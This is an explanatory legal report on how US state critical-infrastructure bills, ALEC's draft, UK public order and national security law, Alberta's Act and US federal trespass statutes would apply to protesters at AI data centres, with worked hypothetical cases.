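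- **Illinois.** Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3093* (2026), the existing offence of trespass at a nuclear facility would cover all critical infrastructure facilities, but only if the intruder meant to damage, destroy or tamper with equipment. The bill went to the Senate's Assignments committee on 29 January and had moved no further by March.
- **Virginia.** SB 743 became law on 6 April, according to LegiList's *Damage or trespass to public services or utilities or critical infrastructure; penalties* (2026). It extends an existing offence to intentional damage to equipment or information technology that provides public services, utilities or other critical infrastructure. A server that runs an emergency-call system would seem to qualify wherever it stands.
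- **Hawaii.** A bill to make any intentional damage to critical infrastructure a felony passed the Senate by 25 votes to none, then failed in the House. It would have added broadband to an existing list, but not data centres, and had no trespass offence.
- **Maryland.** SB 825, on critical infrastructure protection, passed the Senate in March and won a favourable committee report on 8 April. LegiPlex's *Maryland Senate Bill SB825* (2026) showed no enactment by July.

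Police, prosecutors and telecoms companies supported the Hawaii bill, and a committee report in Civil Beat's *SB 2377* (2026) mentions a rise in the theft of copper from communications lines. The public defender's office replied that prosecutors could already charge such acts as damage to another person's property. Existing law grades that offence by severity, from a petty misdemeanour up to a class B felony, which is more serious than the class C felony in the bill. The new offence would therefore have mainly affected people who caused minor damage, such as denting a cabinet.

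### ALEC's 2026 draft

ALEC's *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, a 2026 draft, goes well beyond the pipeline-era bills. It covers drones, hacking, theft, damage, sabotage and terrorist intent as well as entry. The draft defines critical infrastructure by the harm its loss would cause, much as federal law does, but also automatically includes everything on a list. That list names "data centers", with no minimum size, so a prosecutor would apparently not have to prove that anyone depended on a particular data centre.

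Entering an enclosed site or a restricted area, knowingly and without authority, is a misdemeanour. So is getting past a lock, fence or alarm in order to enter. Each state would fill in the exact class. The offence becomes a felony if the person does any of the following:

- enters intending theft, damage, sabotage, another felony or "surveillance of nonpublic security measures"
- carries a dangerous weapon, or a tool adapted for disabling infrastructure
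- causes an injury, a substantial interruption of an essential service, or a financial loss above a figure that the state chooses
- has an earlier conviction under the Act.

The financial test does not require the intruder to have intended the loss. If a state set the threshold at $5,000 and an operator spent $6,000 checking its server halls after a break-in, a prosecutor could try to charge a felony even though the intruder had touched nothing. A low threshold would remove much of the legal difference between a protester and a saboteur.

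Another clause raises any offence to a more serious felony if the person commits it during a declared emergency, even if the emergency does not affect the site. Knowingly defacing infrastructure property is a felony whatever the cost of cleaning it. The draft suggests up to 15 years in prison for stealing property worth less than $25,000, such as a length of cable.

ALEC presents the draft as aimed at dangerous conduct, not protest. The draft includes a finding that peaceful advocacy, journalism and lawful labour activity should not be crimes "merely because they occur near critical infrastructure". Findings explain a law's purpose and can help judges interpret it, but a defendant cannot rely on them directly as exceptions. The terrorist-intent clause offers stronger protection because it requires proof that the person specifically intended to coerce the public or a government, and it provides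 that protest or civil disobedience alone does not establish that intent.

The summary and long title promise more safeguards than the clauses contain:

| Promise | What the clauses provide |
|---|---|
| Protection for lawful protest, journalism and labour activity | A rule on proving terrorist intent; no exception in the entry offence |
| Exceptions | One for people who supply ordinary goods or services, including news coverage and legal advice, without knowing of a planned offence |
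| Savings clauses for federal law | One, on drones |
| Restitution and civil remedies | None |

Organisational liability is also limited. A prosecutor would have to prove either that an agent acted within their authority and for the organisation's benefit, or that a senior manager approved or recklessly tolerated the offence. This is narrower than Wyoming's original bill, under which a group could be fined for encouraging a trespass.

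The gaps may come from careless editing. The draft makes nuclear sites subject to "Section 14" but ends at Section 12, so someone may have cut the missing safeguards from a longer version. A safeguard would be easy to restore, since the trespass statutes in Louisiana and Alabama both include a clause on lawful assembly. Such a clause could help people arrested on a public path after an operator has put up "restricted area" signs, though it would not excuse someone who climbed a fence.

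ALEC still presented the text as a draft in June 2026, and nothing indicates that the organization has adopted it. A draft becomes ALEC policy only after a task force votes on it and the legislators on ALEC's board approve it. Even then, it has no legal force until a state enacts it.

Parts of ALEC's draft are already law in Louisiana, however. House Bill No. 429 has a clause on hacking that is worded much like ALEC's, though it is unclear which text came first. The bill took effect on 1 August 2026, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 804 (HB 429)* (2026). Louisiana previously had the same lower penalties as ALEC's draft for thefts below $25,000. The bill repealed them, so any theft of critical infrastructure can now bring up to 20 years in prison, a $50,000 fine or both. Unauthorised entry can also now be charged as terrorism, with a sentence of 5 to 20 years in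 prison, if the intruder intended to intimidate or coerce the public or a government.

### An hour with a banner

Suppose a woman climbs the fence around a working data centre, holds up a banner for an hour and leaves with the police. She has no earlier convictions, carries no tools, damages nothing and interrupts nothing. The table shows the maximum penalty she could face under ordinary trespass law in Florida and under three special statutes, assuming each statute covers the site.

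| Law | Class | Longest sentence | Largest fine | Is the data centre covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, ordinary trespass | Misdemeanour | 1 year | $1,000 | Yes |
| Florida, critical infrastructure | Felony | 5 years | $5,000 | Only if it counts as a communications facility or other listed site |
| Louisiana, critical infrastructure | Felony | 5 years | $1,000 | Probably, if it is a "data network internet" facility |
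| West Virginia, critical infrastructure | Misdemeanour | 1 year | $1,000 | Perhaps, if it has its own substation |

Florida's special statute raises the maximum sentence for trespass at a working data centre from one year to five. The state's general trespass statutes already allow up to a year when the land is fenced or posted, or when someone is inside the building, and a working data centre normally has staff. ICNL gives 60 days as the usual maximum for trespass on private property in Florida, which would make the special penalty about 30 times as long, but that figure understates the ordinary penalty in this case. A first offender who did no damage would be unlikely to get close to five years, but a felony conviction would still take away her right to possess a gun.

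If the governor of Louisiana or the head of any parish (the state's equivalent of a county) had declared a state of emergency, she would face between three and fifteen years at hard labour for the same unauthorised entry, even if the emergency had nothing to do with the data centre. A second conviction for this offence carries between six months and ten years.

In Texas, neither of the two special offences would apply to her, because she did not intend to damage the facility and did not interrupt its operations. Prosecutors would have to charge her with ordinary trespass.

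## Interference offences and the adding of new sectors

The trespass offences in Florida, Louisiana and West Virginia do not apply to a protester who stays on the public road and stops lorries from reaching a data centre, because she never enters the site. An interference offence can apply to her, because the prosecutor has to prove disruption but not entry or damage.

Section 7 of the *Public Order Act 2023* creates a broad interference offence in England and Wales. It does not name data centres, but ministers can add sectors without a new Act, and in February 2026 they added the life sciences.

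### The elements of section 7

A person commits the offence by doing an act that interferes with the use or operation of "key national infrastructure", if they intend that result or are reckless about it. The offence came fully into force on 3 May 2023, according to Exchange Chambers' *The Public Order Act 2023 (Commencement No.1) Regulations 2023* (2023).

Under section 7 of the *Public Order Act 2023*, an act interferes with infrastructure if it prevents its use or operation "to any extent" for any of its intended purposes, so closing one lane of a motorway could be enough. A significant delay also counts, but the Act doesn't specify a number of minutes, so magistrates or a jury have to decide whether a 40-minute hold-up qualifies. This threshold is lower than the "serious disruption" test for other offences in the Act, such as locking on, where protesters attach themselves to people or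 objects, although ministers sometimes describe the law as a limit on "serious disruption".

Including recklessness widens the offence considerably. A marcher who wants only to be seen can be guilty if she realises that the march will probably close a main road and carries on without good reason.

The Act provides two defences, and the defendant has to prove them:

- The defendant had a reasonable excuse. The Act does not define this, and whether protest itself can be an excuse depends largely on human rights law.
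- The defendant acted wholly or mainly in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute. Technicians who strike over pay and shut down a power station would have this defence. An environmental campaigner who joined their picket to stop the plant's emissions might not.

A person who has a defence can still be arrested. When a Labour MP asked in December 2025 whether strikers could be imprisoned, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, replied that the law protects the right to strike and gives anyone charged a defence. That is true, but a striker might still have to prove that defence in court.

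The maximum sentence is 12 months in prison, a fine or both. The general limit in magistrates' courts rose to 12 months in November 2024, so the six months given in *Protest / Public Order Act*, a guide from the civil liberties group Liberty, is out of date. The guide also records an early use of the offence, against Just Stop Oil protesters whom police arrested on 1 November 2023 and charged the next day. Jones said two years later that most cases charged under the Act were still going on, so the courts had settled less about the Act's meaning than its age would suggest.

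### What the list covers around a data centre

Parliament originally listed nine kinds of infrastructure: roads, railways, air transport, harbours, downstream oil, downstream gas, onshore oil and gas exploration and production, onshore electricity generation, and newspaper printing. The list includes neither water supply nor the electricity grid, although speakers in Parliament have described it as covering utilities.

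Section 8, in the Act's *Part 1 Public order*, defines each kind. Applied to a data centre and its surroundings, the definitions produce an odd pattern:

| What someone obstructs | Does section 7 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A motorway, A road or B road past the gate | Yes |
| An unclassified road to the gate | No |
| A gas pipeline to the site's generators | Probably |
| A power station of 100 MW or more that supplies the public | Yes |
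| A grid substation or power line | Probably not |
| The server halls | Only if they serve a listed activity |

A large gas plant built to power a single data centre is harder to classify. It could easily exceed 100 MW, but section 8 takes its definition of "supply" from the Electricity Act 1989, which mainly deals with electricity carried by a distribution or transmission system. A plant connected directly to the data centre may fall outside that definition.

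A data centre can be covered because of what its customers use it for. Air transport infrastructure includes "any infrastructure" outside an airport that is used to provide air traffic services, and rail infrastructure is also defined by its function. A data centre that runs flight-control or signalling software could therefore qualify without data centres being added to the list. The new life sciences category might also cover a drug company's own computing centre, if it is used mainly for pharmaceutical research. The category would not cover a general AI training site just because one customer designs medicines there.

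This would be an awkward basis for prosecuting someone who blockaded a co-location building. Few people outside the company know whose software runs inside. A court would have to decide whether a protester can intend to interfere with air traffic infrastructure, or be reckless about doing so, without knowing the building contains any.

### How the life sciences joined the list

Section 7 lets the Secretary of State add a kind of infrastructure by regulations. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it allows a minister to change an Act of Parliament without a new Act. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but neither can amend them.

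Jones (2025) set out the government's reasons in a letter to the chair of the Home Affairs Committee on 27 November 2025, the day she laid the draft. She wrote that protesters had deliberately targeted the life sciences and were disrupting supply chains the country would need in a pandemic. She particularly emphasised a reliable domestic supply of research animals. The definition she later gave the Commons covers sites that primarily facilitate pharmaceutical research, development or manufacturing, and anything used for work authorised under the law on animal experiments. That includes university laboratories and the breeders that supply them.

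The regulations passed quickly. A Commons committee debated them on 17 December, and the Commons approved them by 301 votes to 110, on 14 January according to the law firm Mills & Reeve (2026). On 4 February the Lords voted 295 to 62 against an amendment that would have blocked the regulations. They came into force on 12 February, 77 days after Jones laid the draft.

In Hansard's *Draft Public Order Act 2023 ... Regulations 2025* (2025), several MPs argue that a laboratory is not infrastructure in the sense that a motorway or a power station is, an objection that does not depend on opposing animal testing. Kerry McCarthy doubted that the country would grind to a halt if protesters occasionally stopped MBR Acres, which breeds dogs for research, from delivering beagles. Another MP asked "What next? Where does this stop?"

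Lord Willetts, a former science minister, gave the best answer to McCarthy in the Lords debate, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Public Order Act 2023 (Interference With Use or Operation of Key National Infrastructure) Regulations 2025* (2026). International standards often require companies to test a drug on a rodent and a non-rodent before giving it to people, and Britain relies on very few facilities to supply the animals. Losing a few of these facilities could delay medicines across the country. This is a good reason to protect those suppliers, but a much weaker one to protect every licensed laboratory. Jones put the number of licensed establishments at 135.

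Critics also argued that existing law was enough. Peers described death threats, fires at researchers' homes and spikes thrown to puncture tyres. The Bishop of Manchester pointed out that many of these acts were already crimes, so the regulations would matter mainly for conduct that was not yet criminal. An MP asked Jones for examples of protests that only the new law would cover. She said there were some but described the new offence instead of naming one. The police, however, had told the government that their existing powers were insufficient. The government estimated about 40 charges but called the figure highly unpredictable.

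The list's history made the government's position more awkward. According to Baroness Bennett, the Green peer who tried to block the regulations, ministers had refused to add emergency services, health and food when Parliament debated the original bill. Jones herself, then in opposition, had proposed adding emergency services. Lord Kerr, who supported the life sciences sector and had chaired Imperial College, thought food distribution, the National Health Service and broadcasting transmitters were more plausible candidates than a laboratory.

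Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that Parliament had deliberately allowed for additions and that the life sciences "comfortably" met the government's high threshold. He did not say what that threshold was. The bishop had asked how far a future minister could go, and the only limit Hanson gave was that either House could vote down the next set of regulations.

### The claims against the regulations

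The charity Animal Aid has asked the High Court to rule that the regulations are unlawful. *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations*, published by Landmark Chambers, whose barristers represent the charity, sets out its two arguments. Animal Aid argues that Parliament meant the list to contain only infrastructure "essential to national life", and that a broad class of laboratories does not qualify. It also argues that the government consulted unlawfully, because officials spoke to the police and the industry but to no animal protection or protest groups.

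Lawyers for Animals and the campaigner Sole Iriart have brought a second claim. They argue that the minister's power does not cover the life sciences, because they are too different from the original sectors, and that her decision was irrational. Their solicitors, Bates Wells, say police have already used the extended offence to arrest two protesters outside MBR Acres.

At the latest reported stage, both cases had permission to go to a full hearing. Permission is a low hurdle and does not mean that the claimants will probably win. In the second case, Bates Wells quote the court as calling the claim "arguable and, in any event, a matter of public interest".

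A win for the claimants might do little to keep data centres off the list. A data centre is a physical facility on which other services run, so it fits the ordinary meaning of infrastructure better than a beagle farm does. The "essential to national life" test would be a bigger problem for a definition that covered every data centre, because it would be hard to show that a site used only to train a company's next model meets the test. A ruling on consultation could matter more in practice. If the court held that officials must hear from the people whose protests they intend to restrict, a minister adding data centres would probably have to consult residents' groups as well as operators.

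### What adding data centres would take

No minister proposed adding data centres in either debate on the life sciences, and no other speaker mentioned them. That does not rule out a proposal elsewhere, but ministers did not present the life sciences as a first step towards adding data centres.

The Home Secretary could use the existing power to add data centres, by laying draft regulations that add them to section 7 and a definition to section 8. Each House would then vote on the regulations. On the life sciences timetable, the process would take about 11 weeks. The data centres' status as critical national infrastructure would not shorten it, because that is a separate list. The names are easy to confuse, and Bennett complained in an amendment about the meaning of "critical national infrastructure", although the regulations concern *key* national infrastructure.

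The hardest part would be defining which data centres the offence covers. Officials could borrow the thresholds in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but an offence that began at 1 MW could give ten racks of AI chips the same protection as the M25. Parliament chose 100 MW for power stations, and a Conservative minister said in 2022 that small power stations would not be covered. A 100 MW threshold for data centres would still protect a large training site with no outside customers but exclude a small building that runs hospital records.

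Ministers would also need evidence to justify adding data centres. For the life sciences change, the government pointed to protests that were already disrupting supplies to working laboratories. Opponents of data centres, however, have mostly fought planning applications and gathered at building sites. Section 7 protects the "use or operation" of infrastructure, so it would not cover an unfinished data centre. The government's summary of *The Public Order Bill* describes a separate offence of obstructing the construction of major transport works, such as the HS2 railway, but regulations under section 7 could not extend that offence to data centres. Adding data centres to the list would therefore do little about protests like those in Tucson and Amsterdam.

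### Alberta's broader Act

The Canadian province of Alberta passed its Critical Infrastructure Defence Act in 2020, after supporters of Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs blocked railways to oppose a gas pipeline in British Columbia. The Act prohibits wilfully entering "essential infrastructure", damaging it, and obstructing or interfering with it. A lawful right, justification or excuse is a defence to each offence.

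Unlike section 7, the Alberta Act protects construction as well as use and operation. It also has a stricter test for interference, which must make the infrastructure dangerous, useless, inoperative or ineffective, so a long delay may not be enough. An individual's first offence carries a fine of C$1,000 to C$10,000, up to six months in prison, or both, and each day counts as a new offence.

The original list includes pipelines, oil and gas sites, mines, highways, railways, electricity infrastructure and telecommunications equipment, but not data centres. The provincial cabinet can extend it by regulation without a vote in the legislature. It added health-care facilities in 2021, after protests outside hospitals during the pandemic, and a two-kilometre-deep strip of land along the United States border in 2025. The border strip fits the word "infrastructure" much less well than a laboratory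 does.

Alberta's cabinet could therefore protect data centres more easily than British ministers could. A British minister has to defend an extension in two debates and can lose either vote. The life sciences votes were not close, but the government still had to explain itself in public. Alberta's cabinet also has a commercial reason to consider protecting data centres, since the province announced in 2024 that it wanted to attract C$100 billion of investment in AI data centres.

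### A gate, a substation and a boycott

Suppose 30 people sit down at the delivery gate of a working data centre in England and hold up lorries for three hours. If the gate opens onto an unclassified road on an industrial estate, section 7 does not apply today, and the police would rely on the ordinary law of obstruction. If the queue of lorries blocks an A road, the protesters may have committed the section 7 offence by interfering with that road. Kerr told the Lords that a demonstrator outside a laboratory was already covered because he was obstructing the road, but that is true only if the road is a motorway or has an A or B number.

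If ministers had added data centres, the prosecutor would still have to show that the blockade affected the site's use or operation. The servers would normally keep running while a lorry of replacement parts waited outside. The prosecutor could argue that receiving parts is part of operating the site, and the words "to any extent" would support this argument. The case would be much stronger if the lorry carried diesel for the generators during a power cut. In Alberta, even with data centres on the list, three hours without deliveries would rarely make a site inoperative.

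The same group might instead block a country lane that leads to the data centre's substation. Neither the lane nor the substation is on the English list. Adding data centres might change that, depending on how they are defined. The Act's oil and gas categories cover infrastructure used "for or in connection with" an activity. Similar wording for data centres could protect the substation itself, and keeping engineers from planned repairs might then be an offence even if the servers never lost power.

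If the definition covered only the data centre's own buildings, the prosecutor would have to link the blockade to a loss of power there, which would be hard on an ordinary day. But if the power failed and the people in the road refused to move after an engineer in a van told them about it, they would know they might be prolonging the outage, so they would at least be reckless. Alberta's list already includes electricity infrastructure, so a prosecutor there could focus on whether the blockade had made the substation ineffective.

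It is least clear whether the offence covers online campaigns. Activists might, for example, persuade thousands of people to write to a cooling company, which then stops servicing the data centre, and the operator has to shut down a hall. Section 7 refers to "an act" and does not require a physical one. Bennett told the Lords that ministers' written answers on the life sciences had not ruled out applying the offence to online activity or information sharing, which is why campaign groups worry about boycotts.

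If activists run an ordinary boycott campaign that persuades a cooling company to drop a data centre as a customer, a prosecution should fail. The company made its own choice, and English criminal law generally treats another person's free and informed decision as breaking the chain of causation. The activists would also have a strong argument that persuading a business to drop a customer is a reasonable excuse. The police might still investigate, and a small group might abandon its campaign to avoid that risk.

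The activists would be in a much weaker position if they flooded the cooling company's repair line with thousands of false bookings so that no engineer could reach the data centre. The company would not have chosen to withdraw its service. If the data centre were on the list and a hall shut down for lack of repairs, a prosecutor could argue that the activists had caused the interference themselves, even though they acted remotely.

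## Private, government and military sites compared

In England, trespassing in a privately owned data centre is usually only a civil wrong if the person does nothing else. Trespassing on a base of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, is a crime because a minister has signed an order that names the site. American federal law similarly makes it a crime to trespass on military bases and nuclear weapons plants. Most AI data centres have no such protection, but a site can gain it through a lease of federal land or a contract with the armed forces.

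Some trespass on private land is criminal in England too. Under section 68 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a trespasser commits aggravated trespass by doing something intended to intimidate people on the land, or to obstruct or disrupt their lawful activity. The offence easily covers a protester who chains himself to a generator to stop engineers working, but probably not one who stands quietly in a car park with a banner. The maximum sentence is three months in prison.

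### Protected sites

Section 128 of the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* makes it a crime to enter or be on a protected site as a trespasser. The prosecutor does not have to prove damage, disruption or a bad motive. Parliament created the offence after an intruder got into Windsor Castle and a journalist into Buckingham Palace in 2003. According to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005* (2025), prosecutors had been unable to secure an appropriate penalty against any of the intruders in recent high-profile cases.

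Licensed nuclear sites have this protection automatically. It extends to the outermost fence or wall, and the Act treats every gate as closed even when it is open.

Any other site needs an order from the Secretary of State, who can make one only for Crown land, for land that the monarch or the heir to the throne owns privately, or in the interests of national security. A commercial data centre on private land could qualify only on national security grounds. The Secretary of State would have to think designation "appropriate", which is a fairly easy test to meet.

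Forest Lodge, a house in Windsor Great Park, shows how designation works. Its previous tenants had no police protection, but a member of the royal family who had it was about to move in. The security minister signed the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 (Designated Sites under Section 128)* (2025) order on 4 September 2025, and it took effect on 29 September. The order protects the land inside a bold dotted line on an attached map. The Home Office agreed the line with the royal household and the local police, planned signs where appropriate, and held no public consultation. It said the main benefit was that police could arrest an intruder who had committed no other apparent offence.

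Marking a site's boundary on a map avoids most of the problems of definition in American trespass laws, since nobody has to decide what a "data network internet facility" is. It also limits protection to sites a minister has reviewed individually. Ministers can remove a site when its use changes, as they did with the Old War Office in London, which is now a hotel.

Under the Act, a person has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that the site was protected. In England and Wales, the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, must consent to any prosecution. The maximum penalty stated in the Act is 51 weeks in prison, a fine or both.

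### Prohibited places

The *National Security Act 2023* has a separate category of "prohibited places", which includes Crown land used for defence and buildings that the intelligence agencies own or control and use for their work. It also includes any land or building, whoever owns it, used to develop, produce, operate or store weapons "or other equipment or capabilities" of British or foreign armed forces. Ministers do not have to list such a building, because its use alone makes it a prohibited place.

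Protesters are more likely to face the lesser of the Act's two entry offences, under section 5. A person commits it by entering, inspecting or passing over or under a prohibited place when they know, or ought reasonably to know, that they have no authority to do so. Sending in a drone counts, as does taking photographs. The *National Security Act 2023* does not require a harmful purpose for this offence, or expressly require the person to know that the place is prohibited. Section 5 is therefore harsher than section 128 for someone who climbs a fence without knowing what is behind it. The maximum sentence is six months in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and the general maximum for summary offences in England and Wales.

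It is less clear whether section 5 covers photography from a public road. The section treats an act as unauthorised if the person is not entitled to decide whether they may do it, and has no consent from someone who is. A photographer on a pavement can argue that nobody else is entitled to decide whether she may take a picture. The government's guidance *Public access to the Defence estate* (2025) is more useful to walkers on military land than to her. It confirms that entry under a right of way or another legal right of access is not "unauthorised", and that section 5 does not affect photography where people have a right of access or where military byelaws permit it.

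Section 4 carries up to 14 years in prison. It covers even approaching or being near a prohibited place, and looking at photographs of it from another country. The prosecutor must prove that the person's purpose was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, and that the person knew or ought to have known this. The offence is obviously aimed at espionage. A protester who wants to halt production at a weapons factory might argue that her purpose serves the country's interests, and the court would then have to hear evidence about what the factory does.

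Section 6 also gives police powers outside the boundary. An officer can order people out of an adjacent area, including a public road, if the officer reasonably believes this is necessary to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. Anyone who refuses can be jailed for three months. Jonathan Hall, the barrister who reviews these laws for Parliament, lists this power among those that need particular vigilance and specifically mentions protests. In *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*, Hall (2025) also describes the need for the Attorney General's consent as an effective check on prosecutions under the Act, though it does little for people whom an officer has already ordered to leave.

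### Whether a data centre is on either list

No known order has made a commercial data centre a protected site. The main list, in *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 (Designated Sites under Section 128)* (2007), originally named 16 places, including Buckingham Palace, Downing Street, the Ministry of Defence and four GCHQ sites. Ministers later added the defence laboratory at Porton Down, two air force bases and Forest Lodge. GCHQ presumably has large computer halls, but the order protects them as part of an intelligence site.

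A data centre could become a protected site without an order if a company built it inside the same outer fence as a reactor. Section 128 covers licensed nuclear premises and any larger premises they form part of, up to the outermost fence. A trespasser among the servers might therefore commit the offence even if the data centre had no nuclear licence. A data centre across the road from the reactor would not gain this protection.

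Prohibited places are harder to check, because many qualify by how they are used and do not appear on any list. Ministers can also add places by regulations under section 8 if they reasonably consider it necessary to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. They must consider the site's purpose, its technology and "the nature of any information held, stored or processed" there. A data centre fits these factors well, particularly if it holds the files of an advanced AI model that a foreign government might want to steal.

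Ministers can designate a prohibited place without a vote in advance. *The National Security Act 2023 (Prohibited Place) Regulations 2024* (2024) designated a single site that the Home Office judged it necessary to protect. According to UK Parliament's *National Security Act 2023 (Prohibited Place) Regulations 2024* (2024), the department laid the regulations on 2 December 2024 under the "made negative" procedure, in which they become law unless either House objects. Ministers can also designate places by description, so one set of regulations could cover every data centre of a certain kind. By contrast, both Houses would have to approve adding data centres to the interference offence in the Public Order Act.

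*The National Security (Prohibited Places) (Civil Nuclear) Regulations 2023* (2023) already come close to covering AI sites, apparently by accident. They designate Sellafield, Dounreay and other nuclear sites, but also any building that holds information "relating to, or capable of use in connection with, the enrichment of uranium". An AI company that trains models on a large copy of the web almost certainly stores encyclopaedia articles about enrichment. Read literally, the clause would cover its data centre and most university libraries. A court would probably read it as meaning sensitive information, since the minister could hardly have thought it necessary to protect a library. But the regulations do not contain the word "sensitive", so anyone who trespasses at such a site bears the risk that a court will apply the literal reading.

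### Trespass on American federal land

Congress has not created a general offence of trespass on critical infrastructure, but it has created narrower offences for land that the federal government holds for particular purposes. Three of these are relevant here.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1382, it is a crime to enter a military installation for a purpose that a law or regulation forbids, or to return after being removed or ordered to stay away by an officer. The maximum sentence is six months in prison. In *United States v. Apel* (2014), the commander of Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had barred a protester who kept returning to a protest area beside a public highway that crossed the base. The Supreme Court held that the area was part of the installation even though the public had a right to use the road. It did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the protester.

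50 U.S.C. 797 punishes wilful breaches of the Defense Department's security regulations for its property, including rules about who may enter and leave. The department must post the regulations at the site. The maximum prison sentence is one year.

**Energy Department sites.** The Department of Energy runs the laboratories and factories that design and make nuclear weapons. Under 42 U.S.C. 2278a, it can forbid unauthorised entry to land in its custody if it posts the rule. Breaking the rule on open land brings a fine of up to $1,000. If a fence, wall or other barrier encloses the property, the maximum penalty rises to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine.

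Federal penalties for trespassing at military and nuclear sites are lower than those in several state laws on private infrastructure. Someone who enters a listed facility without permission in Florida or Louisiana faces up to five years in prison, compared with six months for entering a bomber base under section 1382. It is hard to see why entering a privately owned pumping station should be a felony when entering a nuclear weapons plant is a misdemeanour. This comparison applies only to entry, because federal prosecutors can bring heavier charges against intruders who cause damage or spy.

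| | Private data centre | UK protected site | UK prohibited place | US military base | US Energy Department nuclear site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may forbid entry?** | The occupier | The occupier | Whoever controls the site | The commander | The department, by posted rule |
| **Is entry alone a crime?** | Usually not in England; often in the US, after notice | Yes | Yes, if the person should know they lack permission | Yes, if a rule forbids it or an officer has barred the person | Yes |
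| **Who guards it?** | Private guards with few special powers | Police, including armed nuclear police at many nuclear sites | Police or private guards, depending on the site | Military police and civilian guards | Often contractors whom the department can authorise to carry guns and make arrests |
| **Photographs and drones** | Photography from public land is generally lawful; ordinary drone rules apply | Section 128 adds no restriction | Either can be a crime without permission | Federal law restricts photographs of vital installations; many bases have drone bans | Site rules restrict cameras; some sites have drone bans |
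| **Protest** | On public land outside | On public land outside | Outside, but police may clear adjacent areas | Very limited inside, and the base may include a public road | On public land outside the posted boundary |

### AI data centres on federal land

Private companies may soon run AI data centres inside the boundaries of government and military sites. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force invited developers to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia. Developers still need leases, a power supply and permits before they can build.

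On a military base, the data centre's location matters more than who owns the servers. An intruder who reaches a data centre inside the guarded perimeter has probably already broken section 1382 by entering the base against the commander's rules. If the leased land lies outside the main fence, the commander may have left day-to-day control to the company, and a defendant could argue that the site is effectively no longer part of the installation. *Apel* weakens that argument because the Court looked at the boundary of the commander's authority, not at who used the land. However, the case concerned a right to use a road, and a long lease to a company gives up much more control.

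As worded, the Energy Department statute could cover a data centre on land the department leases to a company. The government still owns the land, so the department could keep it in its custody and post the entry rule on the company's fence. If the department hands over control or never posts the rule, the federal offence is unlikely to apply, and the company would have to rely on state trespass law.

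State law can also apply on federal land. The federal government has sole criminal jurisdiction on some bases, shares it with the state on others, and at some sites is only an ordinary landowner. Where it has sole or shared jurisdiction, the Assimilative Crimes Act lets federal prosecutors charge a state offence if no federal statute covers the conduct. A prosecutor might want to charge a state felony of infrastructure trespass to avoid the six-month maximum sentence in section 1382. The defence would argue that Congress had already dealt with trespass on bases, and would have a good chance of succeeding.

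A developer and the government could settle much of this in the lease by stating who controls the gate, whose rules apply and who puts up the signs. Protesters will not normally see the lease, so the signs matter most to them.

### A private site with a defence customer

An AI company may also sell computing power to the armed forces from a building on ordinary private land. In the United States, the contract would rarely change the trespass law that applies to an intruder, which is the state's. No officer commands the building, so section 1382 does not apply, and the Defense Department's property rules would matter only if the department had its own property there. A contractor that handles classified work must meet federal security standards, but those standards bind only the contractor.

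In Britain the same contract could make the building a prohibited place, because the test is how the building is used. A server hall that runs drone-control software for the army probably counts as operating a military capability, but one that runs the army's payroll probably doesn't, because the part of the definition that covers private buildings is limited to weapons, equipment and capabilities. Training a general-purpose model that the Ministry of Defence and thousands of other customers later buy falls somewhere between these two cases. The same rules apply if the customer is a foreign army.

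The National Security Act defines "building" to include part of a building. One hall in a co-location centre could therefore be a prohibited place while the halls on either side are not, and an intruder would see no difference between them.

Police have already applied the Act to private arms factories. According to the Scottish Community & Activist Legal Project's *Guide to the National Security Act 2023* (2026), "prohibited place" signs appeared at factories in England in spring 2024 and in Scotland that autumn, after protests over the war in Gaza. In 2025 police charged two activists under section 5 after they locked themselves to a van and blocked the entrance to a Leonardo factory in Edinburgh. A senior prosecutor intervened, and each activist received a £250 fiscal fine, which Scottish prosecutors can offer instead of prosecuting in court. No court therefore had to decide whether blocking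 an entrance counts as entering.

The project campaigns on behalf of activists and knows of no other use of the Act against protesters in Scotland. Still, its account suggests that protesters at a data centre with a military customer might first learn of the site's status from a sign on the fence or a police leaflet.

### Guards and injunctions

The owner of an ordinary data centre can fence it, film it, search visitors as a condition of entry and tell anyone to leave. Guards in England can use reasonable force to remove a trespasser who refuses to go. They have the same power of arrest as any other citizen, which they can use only for indictable offences, when a police officer cannot practicably make the arrest and the guard has a specific reason, such as preventing damage.

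Aggravated trespass and the offences under section 128 and section 5 are all summary offences, so a guard cannot arrest anyone for them. Making entry a crime would therefore help the owner mainly by letting the police arrest the intruder when they arrive. But burglary and criminal damage are indictable, so a guard who catches someone cutting cables can detain them.

Private guards' powers in the United States vary by state. Many states let a private person arrest someone for a felony more readily than for a misdemeanour. A legislature that makes trespass at a data centre a felony may therefore also widen the arrest powers of the company's guards.

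An injunction can be more powerful than either country's ordinary trespass law. In *Wolverhampton City Council v London Gypsies and Travellers* (2023), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that English judges can grant injunctions against people who are not yet identifiable. Oil companies have used such orders to keep protesters out of refineries and fuel terminals. The applicant must show a compelling need, set clear boundaries and a time limit, and publicise the order.

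Breaking an injunction can bring up to two years in prison, so a protester who enters a data centre in breach of one could face a longer sentence than someone convicted under section 128 of trespassing at Buckingham Palace. Courts seldom impose the maximum, and the company has to prove the breach to the criminal standard. But it can get an injunction from a judge without a minister designating the site, which weakens the argument that private owners have no remedy until someone breaks something. The expense is a drawback for a small operator, but a minor one for a company building a large AI data centre.

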